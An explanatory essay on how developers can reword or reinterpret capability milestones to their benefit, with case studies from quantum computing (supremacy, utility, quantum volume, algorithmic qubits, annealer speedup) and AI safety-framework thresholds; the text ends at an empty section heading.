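# Designing capability milestones that resist strategic redefinition by developers

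## What a capability milestone is and who gains from its wording

In October 2019, researchers at Google claimed a milestone called quantum supremacy, the point at which a quantum computer does a task that no ordinary (classical) computer can feasibly do. Arute and Brandão (2019) reported in *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* that Google's Sycamore chip took about 200 seconds to do a calculation that they estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM, which builds rival machines, estimated that the supercomputer would need only two and a half days, and said in *On “quantum supremacy”* that Google had not met the threshold.

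Google and IBM agreed on most of what the chip had done but disagreed about what "no classical computer can feasibly do" means. In its estimate, Google ruled out a method that needed more working memory than the supercomputer had, while IBM let the machine use its hard disks as well.

A *capability milestone* is a stated test of what a technology can do, with a consequence for passing it. Examples include quantum supremacy, artificial general intelligence, and the levels of danger at which AI developers must add safeguards. Investors, contract partners and regulators use such milestones to decide who receives money, credit or a legal duty. The company being tested often helps word them.

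### The parts of a milestone

Suppose a farmers' cooperative promises a robot maker one million euros once its weeding robot "outperforms human weeders". Nobody can tell whether the company has earned the money until somebody settles seven things that the phrase leaves open.

| Part | What it settles | In the weeding contract |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The ability that people care about | Clearing weeds from a vegetable field without hurting the crop |
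| Score | The number that stands in for the goal, and the pass mark | Share of weeds removed in an hour; to pass, the robot must beat the comparator and destroy under 2% of crop plants |
| Comparator | The rival method, machine or group of people | Three experienced workers with hoes |
| Verification | How anyone finds out whether the reported score is true | An inspector counts weeds and crop plants before and after |
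| Burden of proof | Who must show what, and what holds until they do | The company must show a pass in three fields; until then the robot has not passed |
| Judge | Who decides | An agronomist whom both sides choose |
| Consequence | What follows from a pass | The cooperative pays one million euros |

If the contract leaves a row blank, the company can fill it in later, after it has seen what its robot does well. Without the limit on crop damage, a robot that strips the field bare would pass. Without a named comparator, the company can compare its robot with one tired novice. It might offer the robot's own camera log as verification, which would leave out any weeds the camera failed to recognise. And if the claim stands until someone refutes it, the cooperative has to hire a crew and pay for a new comparison. The consequence differs from the other six parts because it determines how much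 anyone cares about them, and few people would bother to stretch a milestone that pays nothing.

*Strategic redefinition* means changing what a milestone requires, or how it is measured, in a way that benefits the developer being tested. This includes altering the milestone's text and filling in late a detail that the text left open. People also change tests for honest reasons, such as to correct a scoring mistake, so a change that helps the developer justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bad faith.

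### Two directions of incentive

The million euros makes the weeding contract a *reward milestone*, meaning that the developer benefits from passing and therefore gains by claiming it early. If the county also required a paid attendant to stand beside any robot that "can work a field unsupervised", that rule would set a *restriction threshold*. Passing would then burden the developer, who would gain by denying or delaying it.

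The company now wants opposite things from the wording for the same robot. For the bonus, it prefers a low pass mark, a weak comparator and permission to count its best run. For the attendant rule, it wants "unsupervised" to mean a whole season in any weather and a failed run to count as evidence that the robot lacks the ability. It also wants the burden of proof to switch, so that for the bonus its claim of success stands until someone refutes it, while for the rule the robot counts as harmless until someone proves otherwise. Its effort in testing may differ too, because a company that hopes for a low result has little reason to tune the robot beforehand.

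Developers can have reason to understate capabilities as well as exaggerate them. A very demanding pass mark guards against inflated claims, but a developer may also want one in a rule that restricts its work, because the restriction is then harder to trigger.

### Quantum computing: a reward milestone

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A *qubit*, its quantum counterpart, also gives 0 or 1 when measured, but before that its state is a blend of the two, which physicists describe with a pair of complex numbers called amplitudes. The squared size of each amplitude gives the probability of that result. Several qubits need one amplitude for every possible string of results: four for two qubits (00, 01, 10 and 11), eight for three, and 2ⁿ for n. These amplitudes don't provide extra storage, because measuring n qubits reliably yields only on the order of n ordinary bits, as Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025)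 point out in *The vast world of quantum advantage*.

A *gate* is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes. A *circuit* is a sequence of gates, and its depth is the number of layers. According to IBM, Sycamore's hardest circuit had 53 qubits, a depth of 20, 430 two-qubit gates and 1,113 single-qubit gates.

Real gates make small errors, and this *noise* accumulates. If every two-qubit gate worked 99% of the time, the chance that all 430 worked would be 0.99⁴³⁰, or about 1.3%. *Fidelity* measures how close a produced quantum state is to the intended one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Google predicted a fidelity of only 0.002 for the full circuit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reviewed Google's paper for the journal *Nature*, described the output in *Quantum supremacy* as roughly 99.8% uniform randomness and 0.2% the intended distribution. Detecting such a faint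 signal takes many more than 1/0.002², or 250,000, samples. Sycamore produced a million in 200 seconds.

*Classical simulation* means reproducing a quantum computer's output on ordinary computers. The direct method stores every amplitude in a list and updates the whole list for each gate, so each extra qubit doubles the list. At eight bytes per amplitude, 53 qubits fill about 72 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Fifty-five qubits fill about 288 petabytes, more than the 250 petabytes of disk on Summit, the supercomputer in the dispute. Aaronson estimated that 60 qubits would take 33 Summits and 70 would take enough Summits to fill a city.

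The classical computation required does not always grow this way. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) lists several types of circuit that classical computers handle efficiently, including those with little entanglement, the quantum correlation that makes it impossible to describe qubits individually. A classical computer also has less work to do if it only has to match a noisy output. At a fidelity of 0.1%, it needs about a thousandth of the computation. No one has proved that the apparently hard circuits are hard for every possible classical method. A claim of supremacy can therefore lapse without any change to the chip or the definition. In 2021, *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* estimated that a newer supercomputer could complete Sycamore's hardest task within a week. Aaronson had already compared supremacy to the eradication of measles, which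 people can achieve, lose for a while and achieve again.

Google's task was *random circuit sampling*. *Quantum simulation using noisy unitary circuits and measurements* (2021) describes the procedure. The experimenter picks a circuit at random, runs it, measures every qubit, and records the resulting string of zeros and ones, then repeats the run many times with the same circuit. Some strings should come up more often than others, because amplitudes reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. A statistic called the linear cross-entropy benchmark tests whether the machine tends to produce the strings that theory predicts are likely. Pure noise scores about 0 and a noiseless machine about 1. The strings have no use outside the test, but the definition of supremacy does not require the task to be useful.

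*Quantum advantage* is a looser term that, at its broadest, means a quantum computer outperforming classical computing on a task. Communications of the ACM's *How Far Away Is Quantum Supremacy?* treats it as interchangeable with supremacy, while *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) uses it for several distinct comparisons.

Money depends on how a milestone is worded. Huang and colleagues note that quantum ventures attract billions of dollars, and they use the term "pseudo-advantage" for an apparent quantum win that an overlooked classical method later matches. A developer has little reason to look for that method. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), which reports on a May 2024 workshop, concludes that separate groups should build the quantum and classical sides of any comparison.

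Rivals gain too, usually from stricter wording. In *A framework for quantum advantage*, Lanes, Beji and colleagues (2025), researchers at IBM and at Pasqal, another maker of quantum computers, proposed a definition with two requirements. Someone must be able to rigorously validate the output, and the machine must beat classical computing alone on efficiency, cost or accuracy. They argued that several earlier claims, including Google's from 2019, "remain unsubstantiated" under the validation requirement. In July 2026 IBM announced three demonstrations in *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* that, by its account, met both requirements.

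The definition is not bad just because the sequence is convenient for IBM. Aaronson had no stake in IBM's machines and called Google's experiment historic, but his main complaint as a reviewer six years earlier was the lack of direct verification. Lanes and colleagues also ask that every claim of advantage be open to refutation. Other researchers can judge the criteria on their merits. *Quantum kernels on breast data* (2026), for example, uses them as a checklist while stressing that nobody has adopted them as a standard.

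### AI: both kinds at once

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes only some of the seven parts. It has a goal and a partial comparator, but doesn't specify which humans or what tools they have. It uses the word "most" in place of a score, and it leaves out verification, burden of proof and judge.

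On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, soon said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI stood to gain mostly prestige, since Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

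The same model had also reached a *dangerous-capability threshold*, a level of ability, for example in cyberattack, at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. A *safety framework* is the published policy in which a developer ties safeguards to such thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these policies as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) names the three best known: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The evaluation group METR found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

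Regulators have sometimes used thresholds that are easier to measure than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have less room to dispute this threshold than a word like "dangerous", but the amount of computation used in training is only a rough indicator of what a model can do.

Developers' own wording can leave much more room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that assigns a model to the critical level "if we assess that it would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". The word "we" leaves the judgment to the developer, and "uniquely" makes it depend on what else an attacker could use. A dangerous model may therefore fall below the critical level because another model already offers the same help.

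Incentives do not fully determine what a company does, however. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and slowed the model down. The company then declared the threshold reached and kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had reasons to deny reaching the threshold, so its acceptance of this burden counts against any theory that companies always do so. Two facts complicate the example. Declaring a model dangerously capable also advertises its capability. And *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company was revising the framework that contains the threshold. A revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but here the company was revising a rule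 that applied to itself.

A model's test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. For example, AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, when run with the benchmark's standard test software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A company claiming a reward milestone would quote the higher score, while one facing a restriction threshold would be tempted to stop testing at the lower one.

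### Goodhart's law, and why gaming is a different problem

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that monetary measures stopped working once central banks adopted them as targets. Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording in 1997, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

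El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how badly a measure fails depends on how often the gap between it and the true goal is extremely large. In the weeding contest, the robot with the best count is still a good robot if the inspector's count is only off by a few weeds either way. But if a few robots bury weeds where the inspector cannot see them, those robots take the top places in the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the score further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

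*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three well-known practices in AI: training on public data that includes the test questions, reporting selectively, and tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. These are mostly ways of *gaming* a measure, in which the developer changes the machine, or how it is prepared or presented, to meet the existing wording. In strategic redefinition, the developer changes the wording instead. The robot maker games the contract by training its robot on the plot that the inspector will use. It redefines the contract by persuading the cooperative to count only weeds taller than five centimetres, which does not make the robot any better at weeding.

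A test on a fresh plot exposes gaming, and comparing dated copies of the contract exposes redefinition. Preventing one can make the other easier. A test that never changes is hard to redefine but easy to prepare for. Changing it every year makes preparation harder, but also gives the developer a yearly chance to argue about what it should contain. The cooperative can get some protection against both by changing the plot each season and keeping the contract's wording the same, provided that someone other than the robot maker picks the plot.

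## Replacing the goal or the score

A robot maker that gets a contract changed so that only tall weeds count has replaced the score but not the goal. A developer can also replace the goal by arguing that people should care about a different ability. Quantum computing companies have done both since 2019, and some physicists say that the sceptics have too.

### Supremacy, utility and advantage

The physicist John Preskill proposed the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for tasks "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers" (quoted in Hangleiter (2026), *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*). The tasks did not have to be useful. Preskill explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* that "quantum advantage" had seemed too weak, because a horse that wins by a nose also has an advantage. The term "quantum advantage" has since acquired more conditions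 than "quantum supremacy" had.

In 2019, IBM objected to both Google's estimate and the name. It argued that the public would misread "supremacy", and that quantum computers would work alongside classical ones and never reign over them. Preskill had expected complaints that the word added to the hype, but not that it recalled white supremacy. IBM's objections served its interests, since a competitor had just claimed the milestone, but they would have applied equally to an IBM chip.

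In June 2023 IBM introduced its own goal, called "utility". Its researchers used Eagle, a 127-qubit processor, to calculate how an array of tiny magnets changes over time, running circuits of up to 2,880 gates, according to IBM's *Utility Webinar* (2025). Because the processor was noisy, they extrapolated from its results to estimate what an error-free machine would have produced, and checked these estimates against exact solutions where they existed. The estimates were more accurate than the approximations that colleagues at Berkeley had calculated on a supercomputer.

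Abhinav Kandala of IBM, interviewed by Schirber in *A Moving Target for Quantum Advantage*, defined utility as an accurate solution to a problem that classical computers can't solve *exactly*. The second condition is easy to meet with 127 qubits, because a full list of amplitudes would have 2¹²⁷ entries, or about 10³⁸, more than any computer could store. An accurate result therefore still counts as utility if an approximate classical method can match it with little computation.

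Classical methods soon matched it. IBM announced the experiment on 14 June, and on 28 June *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing* (Begušić and Chan, 2023) reported simulating the same circuits on a single core of a laptop. Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute used a tensor network, which compresses the list of amplitudes by neglecting some of the entanglement. They needed fewer than about a billion numbers and got more accurate answers than the quantum computer. Tindall told Schirber that some of the simulations could run on a mobile phone.

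These simulations did not refute IBM's claim as IBM had worded it. Lucero, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, noted at the time that IBM had said from the start it expected someone to replicate the calculation classically. Kandala called the response exactly what the team had hoped for. The name "utility" is harder to defend, because most readers would take it to mean that somebody needs the answer, which the definition does not require. The name therefore suggests a harder goal than supremacy, even though IBM had chosen an easier comparator than supremacy requires.

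Two years later IBM again chose a stronger classical comparator. *The dawn of quantum advantage* (IBM, 2025) explained that utility had meant going beyond brute-force simulation, whereas advantage means outperforming all classical methods. The definition IBM published with Pasqal doesn't make clear whether the task must be useful. Lanes and colleagues introduce the milestone as an advantage on "practical, real-world computational tasks", but their two criteria, validation and outperforming classical computing, apply to any information processing task. A company could therefore meet both criteria with a useless calculation and quote the introduction to present the result as practical.

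Huang and colleagues took a different approach and described an ideal with five properties:

- *Predictability*: there is rigorous evidence for the advantage, ideally before anyone builds the machine.
- *Typicality*: it holds for a substantial share of the problems that naturally occur.
- *Robustness*: it survives noise and imperfections.
- *Verifiability*: someone can check the answer efficiently.
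- *Usefulness*: the answer has practical value.

Quantum recommendation systems show why predictability comes first. An early quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than any classical algorithm, until researchers found a classical one with comparable performance.

Preskill left usefulness out of the 2012 term but included it in the 2025 list he wrote with three co-authors. The two positions are compatible, because the 2012 term named a first milestone and the 2025 list describes the best possible outcome. Random circuit sampling does well on predictability and badly on usefulness, and its results can't be verified directly at the largest sizes. The list helps a reader see what a claim lacks, but it has no pass mark, so it can't be used to decide whether a company has earned a payment.

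### Whether the sceptics moved the goal

Hangleiter, a theorist at Berkeley and ETH Zürich, informally polled other quantum computing researchers on whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Fewer than half said yes, though he had expected overwhelming agreement. Hangleiter thinks it has been achieved, but concedes that the task in the strongest experiments is nearly useless.

The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved*, an article about an earlier version of his argument, accuses the sceptics of changing the standard after the first supremacy claims. It argues that researchers then began to insist on a useful task, although "that requirement was never part of the original deal".

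The accusation is right about supremacy, since Preskill had excluded usefulness seven years before Google's experiment. It is weaker for advantage, which never had one agreed definition. It also leaves out most of the sceptics' objections, which don't depend on usefulness. The reason sceptics most often gave Hangleiter was that classical computers had caught up with Google's 2019 result, though many who gave it did not know about the larger experiments since. Lanes and colleagues object that nobody can validate the output. The philosopher Amit Hagar argued in a July 2026 preprint that all but one of the flagship demonstrations on noisy machines had, within 18 months, been reproduced classically, been found to have a structure that classical computers can exploit, or been covered by a theorem.

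In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson replied to Hagar that the sampling experiments had clearly begun to outperform existing classical computers about two years earlier. He sounds much like the critics on usefulness, saying that the real goal since the 1990s has been a scalable, error-corrected machine and that the supremacy experiments let researchers turn to it.

Defenders of the experiments have also adjusted the goal. Hangleiter requires a programmable device and a gap that widens as the problem grows, and neither condition appears in the 2012 phrase. He says perhaps the trickiest question in the debate is what task the noisy machines actually performed, and he offers three candidates. The most natural is to produce samples whose distribution is close to the ideal one, but checking that would take exponentially many samples. Another is to reach a given cross-entropy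 score, the number the experimenters reported. Hangleiter prefers a third, in which the machine must sample from a quantum state of some minimum fidelity, measured in whatever way an examiner specifies.

On that reading the experiments succeed, but in nearly all of them the team measured each circuit in only one way, so we have to assume that other measurements would have gone equally well. Hangleiter thinks that physicists should be comfortable with this assumption, but that a cryptographer, who has to consider a dishonest seller, might not be. If Google and its critics had agreed in 2018 on which of the three tasks counted, there would be less to argue about now.

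### Quantum volume

Changing the score can be less conspicuous than changing the goal, because the milestone keeps its name. In 2017 IBM introduced a score called *quantum volume*, to replace the habit of ranking machines by their number of qubits. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a number n, and build a random circuit with n qubits and n layers. In each layer, pair up the qubits at random and apply a random two-qubit gate to each pair.
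2. Calculate on a classical computer how likely each output string is, and label the likelier half of the strings "heavy".
3. Run the circuit many times on the quantum computer and count the heavy strings. A perfect machine produces them about 85% of the time and pure noise 50%.
4. Repeat with many random circuits. The machine passes at size n if heavy strings make up more than two-thirds of the output, with enough runs to rule out luck.
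5. Find the largest n at which the machine passes. Its quantum volume is 2ⁿ.

A large chip with poor gates fails early, as does a small chip with excellent ones. Baldwin, Mayer and colleagues (2022), at the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, describe the test as sensitive to the number of qubits, their fidelity and how they connect. But step 2 requires a classical simulation, so nobody can run the test on circuits that classical computers can't simulate.

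On 1 October 2020, IonQ announced a 32-qubit machine with an "expected quantum volume greater than 4,000,000" (IonQ, 2020). The record, which Honeywell had announced the day before, was 128. Since 128 is 2⁷ and 4 million is roughly 2²², IonQ was forecasting a pass with 22 qubits and 22 layers, when the best machine had managed seven of each. *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Quantum Computer*, a post on the company's blog by its chief executive, Peter Chapman (2020), dropped the caution and described gate errors low enough for a quantum volume of "at least 4,000,000".

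*Startup IonQ drastically ups the quantum computing ante* (Hackett, 2020) reported that IonQ released no detailed specifications with the claim. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg compared the announcement to unveiling a sports car without any track data. myMotherLode's *IonQ claims it has built the most powerful quantum computer yet* reported that IonQ had never used quantum volume before, and that a spokesperson said the company didn't necessarily consider it the best measure.

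### Algorithmic qubits

Ten weeks later IonQ proposed a replacement, *algorithmic qubits*, or AQ. In *Scaling IonQ's Quantum Computers*, Chapman (2020) complained that quantum volumes would soon be too long to fit on a screen. Without error correction, a machine's AQ was roughly the base-2 logarithm of its quantum volume, so the forecast of 4 million became 22. Taking the logarithm shortens the numbers without changing how machines rank. AQ also kept quantum volume's main virtue, which is that extra qubits don't raise the score when gate errors are too high. Chapman pointed out that a chip with 95% gate fidelity would score 3 whether it had 72 qubits or a million.

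In February 2022 IonQ kept the name and replaced the test. In IonQ's *Algorithmic Qubits* (2022), the company argued that useful programs produce structured answers, unlike random circuits, and that customers want to know how well a machine runs such programs. AQ would therefore have "no formal relationship" to quantum volume. The new procedure has five steps:

1. Take a published set of circuits based on well-known quantum algorithms. Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Algorithmic qubit benchmark* counts 14 circuits for each number of qubits.
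2. Translate each circuit into basic gates with a fixed version of a standard compiler, and record the number of qubits and of two-qubit gates.
3. Optimise the circuit further if desired, then run it. The optimised circuit must perform the same operation, and the optimiser must not target a particular benchmark. The tester may also correct for errors afterwards, if the report mentions it.
4. Compare the measured distribution with the correct one by calculating F = (Σ √(P_ideal × P_output))², with the sum taken over all output strings. The circuit passes if F, minus a margin for statistical error, exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37.
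5. Find the largest N for which every circuit with at most N qubits and N² two-qubit gates passes. That N is the machine's AQ.

The post also announced that Aria, IonQ's latest machine, had scored 20. Aria had passed every circuit in the set with up to 20 qubits and 400 two-qubit gates.

A machine that averages one error per N² gates has about a 1/e chance of running N² gates without an error, so at this pass mark a score of N should mean roughly one error per N² gates. But the tester counts the gates in step 2, before optimisation, and runs the circuit in step 3, after it, so the machine may have run far fewer than N² gates.

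### Quantinuum's objection

Quantinuum, a direct competitor of IonQ that also builds trapped-ion machines, attacked the test on two grounds in *Debunking algorithmic qubits* (2024).

One was compilation. The largest phase estimation circuit needed for a score of 32 officially contains 992 two-qubit gates. Quantinuum reduced this to 141 with pytket, its freely available compiler. IonQ's Forte has a reported gate fidelity of 99.35%. Considering only two-qubit errors, its chance of getting through 992 gates without a mistake is 0.9935⁹⁹², or 0.16%. For 141 gates it is 40%, just above the pass mark. Quantinuum argued that the benchmark circuits shrink this much because of how their designers built them, and that a customer's own program may not shrink as much.

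The other ground was *plurality voting*. The tester runs a calculation in many variants, for instance by assigning different ions to each qubit, and keeps the most common answer. Suppose a machine gives the right string 30% of the time and scatters its errors over millions of other strings. It would fail the 0.37 threshold. But among 25 variants, the right string turns up about seven times and a wrong one rarely turns up twice, so the vote is almost always correct. The method works only when the correct output is one string or a few, not when it is spread thinly over many strings, as in random circuit sampling.

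Quantinuum scored both companies' machines with and without voting, using IonQ's public data for Forte. It allowed compilation in all four cases.

| Machine | Qubits | AQ without voting | AQ with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ Forte | 30 | 9 | 29 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 32 | 26 | 32 |

Voting narrowed a 17-point gap to three points. It also raised H2-1 to the highest score its 32 qubits allow, so the test can no longer measure any improvement.

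Quantinuum has an obvious interest in this result. It prefers quantum volume, on which its H2-1 had scored 2¹⁶, and it estimated Forte's at only about 2⁵. It warned that details of Forte's qubits and compilation could skew that estimate. More recently, Quantinuum's *Quantum Milestone* reported a benchmark on which the company's machines ran larger circuits than Google's and IBM's. Still, anyone can repeat the gate count with free software, and the weakness of voting follows from how voting works. Quantinuum also points out that IonQ took its circuits from a study by an industry consortium, the QED-C, which explicitly forbids both practices.

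IonQ does not appear to have answered the post directly, but it had defended its rules two years earlier, arguing that the benchmark should cover the whole system, including the compiler and the software that reduces errors, because that is what a customer buys. The rules also require disclosure and prohibit any correction that uses knowledge of the right answer. This is a reasonable defence of compilation, at least where compilation also shrinks customers' programs, but a weaker defence of voting. Voting doesn't require knowledge of the right answer, but it does benefit when the answer is a single string, and the people who chose the benchmark circuits knew which ones had such answers.

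No neutral party has settled the matter. IonQ or Quantinuum produced all 13 AQ scores listed on Quantum Benchmark Zoo, including those for IBM and Rigetti machines. The site urges caution about results with a conflict of interest.

### How 28 points became a factor of 268 million

In September 2025 IonQ announced that its Tempo system had reached AQ 64, up from 36 nine months earlier, and described the new score as "more than 268,435,456 times more powerful". That figure is exactly 2⁶⁴ divided by 2³⁶, or 2²⁸, so the calculation is correct but the words "more than" are not. In a blog post the following month, IonQ (2025) gave the same multiple over a score of 35, for which the same method yields 2²⁹, or about 537 million.

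The larger problem is that the ratio compares numbers of possible output strings, and that number doubles with each extra qubit regardless of how well the machine works. IonQ's own definition includes more modest comparisons.

| Quantity | At AQ 36 | At AQ 64 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (N) | 36 | 64 | 1.8 times |
| Two-qubit gates allowed (N²) | 1,296 | 4,096 | 3.2 times |
| Possible output strings (2ᴺ) | 69 billion | 18 quintillion | 268 million times |

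A threefold increase in circuit size is a real improvement, though that figure is based on gate counts before optimisation. IonQ stopped using quantum volume in 2020 because exponential numbers grow too fast to be readable, but in 2025 it converted its logarithmic score back into an exponential number for the headline.

IonQ also said in the release that Tempo's computational space was 36 quadrillion times larger than that of IBM's publicly available systems. That is 2⁵⁵, from the 55-point difference between Tempo's score of 64 and a score of 9 for IBM. IonQ had itself tested IBM's Kingston processor that month and given it a 9. According to Quantum Benchmark Zoo, it is unknown whether IonQ used advanced compilation or error mitigation in that test, as it did for its own machine. Expressing the difference as a ratio magnifies any unfairness in the test, because each point wrongly withheld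 from IBM doubles the result.

The score also doesn't show that Tempo did anything that classical computers can't do. To calculate F, the tester needs the correct distribution for each circuit, so someone must already have known the answers. IonQ's estimate that simulating Tempo could take up to a billion graphics processors must therefore refer to other calculations.

IonQ presented AQ 64 as a target met three months early. The number matches its 2020 roadmap, but the company had planned to reach it through error correction. According to *IonQ's roadmap* (2020), which quotes a VentureBeat report, 16 physical qubits would encode each error-corrected one. That would have taken 1,024 physical qubits. The machine that scored 64 had a register of 64 qubits, and IonQ credited better compilation and error mitigation for part of the gain.

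The goal behind the number also changed. In 2020 Chapman expected IonQ to achieve "broad quantum advantage" by 2025. In a 2025 post, the company said that Tempo was expected to be capable of commercial advantage "for certain applications", and described broad commercial advantage as its next aim. It began the same post by saying that it had delivered on every past roadmap commitment.

IonQ then dropped AQ and said it would instead report physical qubits, gate fidelity, logical (error-corrected) qubits and their error rates, and application benchmarks. These measures are standard in the industry and harder to inflate by voting, so the change may well give customers better information. It also means IonQ will not have to extend a score that had just reached its target.

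### Telling honest revision from strategic redefinition

Some of these changes were improvements, and a rule against all revision would have kept the industry measuring progress by qubit count. Three questions help distinguish improvements from strategic redefinitions. Did the developer announce the new wording before it knew the result? Who gains from the change? Did anyone apply the new wording to old results and to rivals' results under the same conditions? The third question matters most, because a developer that has found a better measure should be willing to apply it to its own past claims, even if they then look weaker.

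| Change | Announced before the result? | Who gains? | Old and rival results rescored? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum volume to its logarithm (IonQ, 2020) | After the forecast of 4 million | Nobody; the ranking stays the same | Yes, since any quantum volume converts | Honest |
| New test for AQ (IonQ, 2022) | No, in the same post as Aria's score | IonQ | Rivals on unequal terms; IonQ's forecast of 22 not at all | Strategic, though well documented |
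| AQ 64 as a kept promise (IonQ, 2025) | New test yes, but after the promise | IonQ | No | Strategic |
| Utility (IBM, 2023) | No, with the experiment | IBM | No | A new and easier milestone with a misleading name |
| Usefulness as a condition (sceptics, after 2019) | No | Google's rivals; independent academics gain little | Yes, it counts against every sampling experiment | A moved goal, if the claim was supremacy |
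| Advantage (IBM and Pasqal, 2025) | Before IBM's 2026 claims, after Google's | IBM and Pasqal | Yes, including IBM's own | Unclear |

The "unequal terms" in the 2022 case come from IonQ's own charts, which show Aria's results after error mitigation beside results for IBM and Quantinuum machines that IonQ had taken from the QED-C study. A developer can redefine a milestone to its own benefit and still be open about how, as IonQ was in publishing its rules, code and full data. Quantinuum could not have made its objection without them.

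The AQ 64 case shows why it isn't enough to check that a milestone's wording came before the result. The test dated from 2022, more than three years before Tempo passed it, but IonQ had made the promise in 2020, and investors had heard it under the earlier meaning. The check should use the date when people began to rely on the milestone. IonQ could have avoided this problem by restating its roadmap in 2022, with a new target for each year under the new rules.

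IBM and Pasqal's definition is the hardest to judge. It came out the year before IBM claimed to have met it, but Pasqal builds a different kind of machine. The definition also disqualifies IBM's own utility experiment, which approximate classical methods had matched. In May 2026, while several of its partners were announcing looser kinds of advantage, IBM repeated that it required rigorous validation.

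Other facts point the opposite way. The definition downgraded Google's result six years after the event. For random circuit sampling, Lanes and colleagues recognise only full error correction as a universally accepted guarantee, and they call that unlikely in the near term. For other problems they accept error mitigation with proven error bounds, an approach in which IBM and its partners have invested heavily. IBM's partners were already making their first claims when the definition appeared, so Lanes and colleagues had some idea which results it would favour. IBM also wrote, in the same note that upheld the strict definition, that its partners' work proved "useful quantum is here, now".

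One would expect all of this from researchers who work on error mitigation because they believe in it, but also from a company writing a test that it can pass. The two explanations predict different behaviour if a classical method overtakes one of IBM's 2026 results. A company that takes its definition seriously will then withdraw the claim and leave the definition unchanged.

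## Choosing what the machine must beat

IBM's definition of quantum advantage requires a quantum computer to outperform classical computing alone, but does not specify what the classical side may use. Classical computers range from a laptop to a supercomputer with 42 million cores, and programmers usually know several algorithms for the same problem. "Faster than a classical computer" becomes a usable test only once someone specifies the algorithm, the hardware, the accuracy both sides must reach and the effort that goes into tuning each side.

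### Five kinds of speedup

The Canadian company D-Wave was selling quantum computers years before Google's supremacy experiment. Its machines are *annealers*, which only search for the lowest-energy arrangement of many linked two-way switches. A user encodes an optimisation problem so that this arrangement represents the best answer. The closest classical counterpart is simulated annealing, a program that makes random changes and, as it runs, becomes less likely to accept those that raise the energy.

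*Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) defines speedup as the ratio S(N) = C(N)/Q(N), where C(N) and Q(N) are the times that a classical and a quantum device take on a problem of size N. Each time is for one particular algorithm on one particular device. The paper distinguishes five kinds of speedup by the classical algorithm used for C.

| Kind of speedup | What the quantum device must beat | Difficulty |
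|---|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible classical algorithm, with a proof | Few such proofs exist |
| Strong | The best possible classical algorithm, known or not | For many problems nobody knows how fast that would be |
| Plain "quantum speedup" | The best available classical algorithm | Experts must agree which one is best, and their view changes over time |
| Potential | One chosen algorithm, or a chosen set | The developer can choose a poor one |
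| Limited | A classical version of the device's own method | A better method of another type may exist |

Rønnow and colleagues then tested a D-Wave Two with up to 503 qubits on random problems. They compared it only with its classical counterparts and found no evidence of speedup across the whole data set. Results for subsets of the problems were inconclusive.

Rønnow and colleagues also showed how an experimenter can produce a false speedup by accident. An annealer finds the best answer only some of the time, so the user repeats the run. If one run succeeds 10% of the time, 44 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. Longer runs succeed more often, and each problem size has its own best run length. An experimenter who uses long runs at every size wastes time on the small problems, so the total time rises only slowly as problems grow and the method appears to scale well. When they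 compared two classical programs this way, one appeared to get faster relative to the other as problems grew, though it was actually getting slower.

### "100 million times faster"

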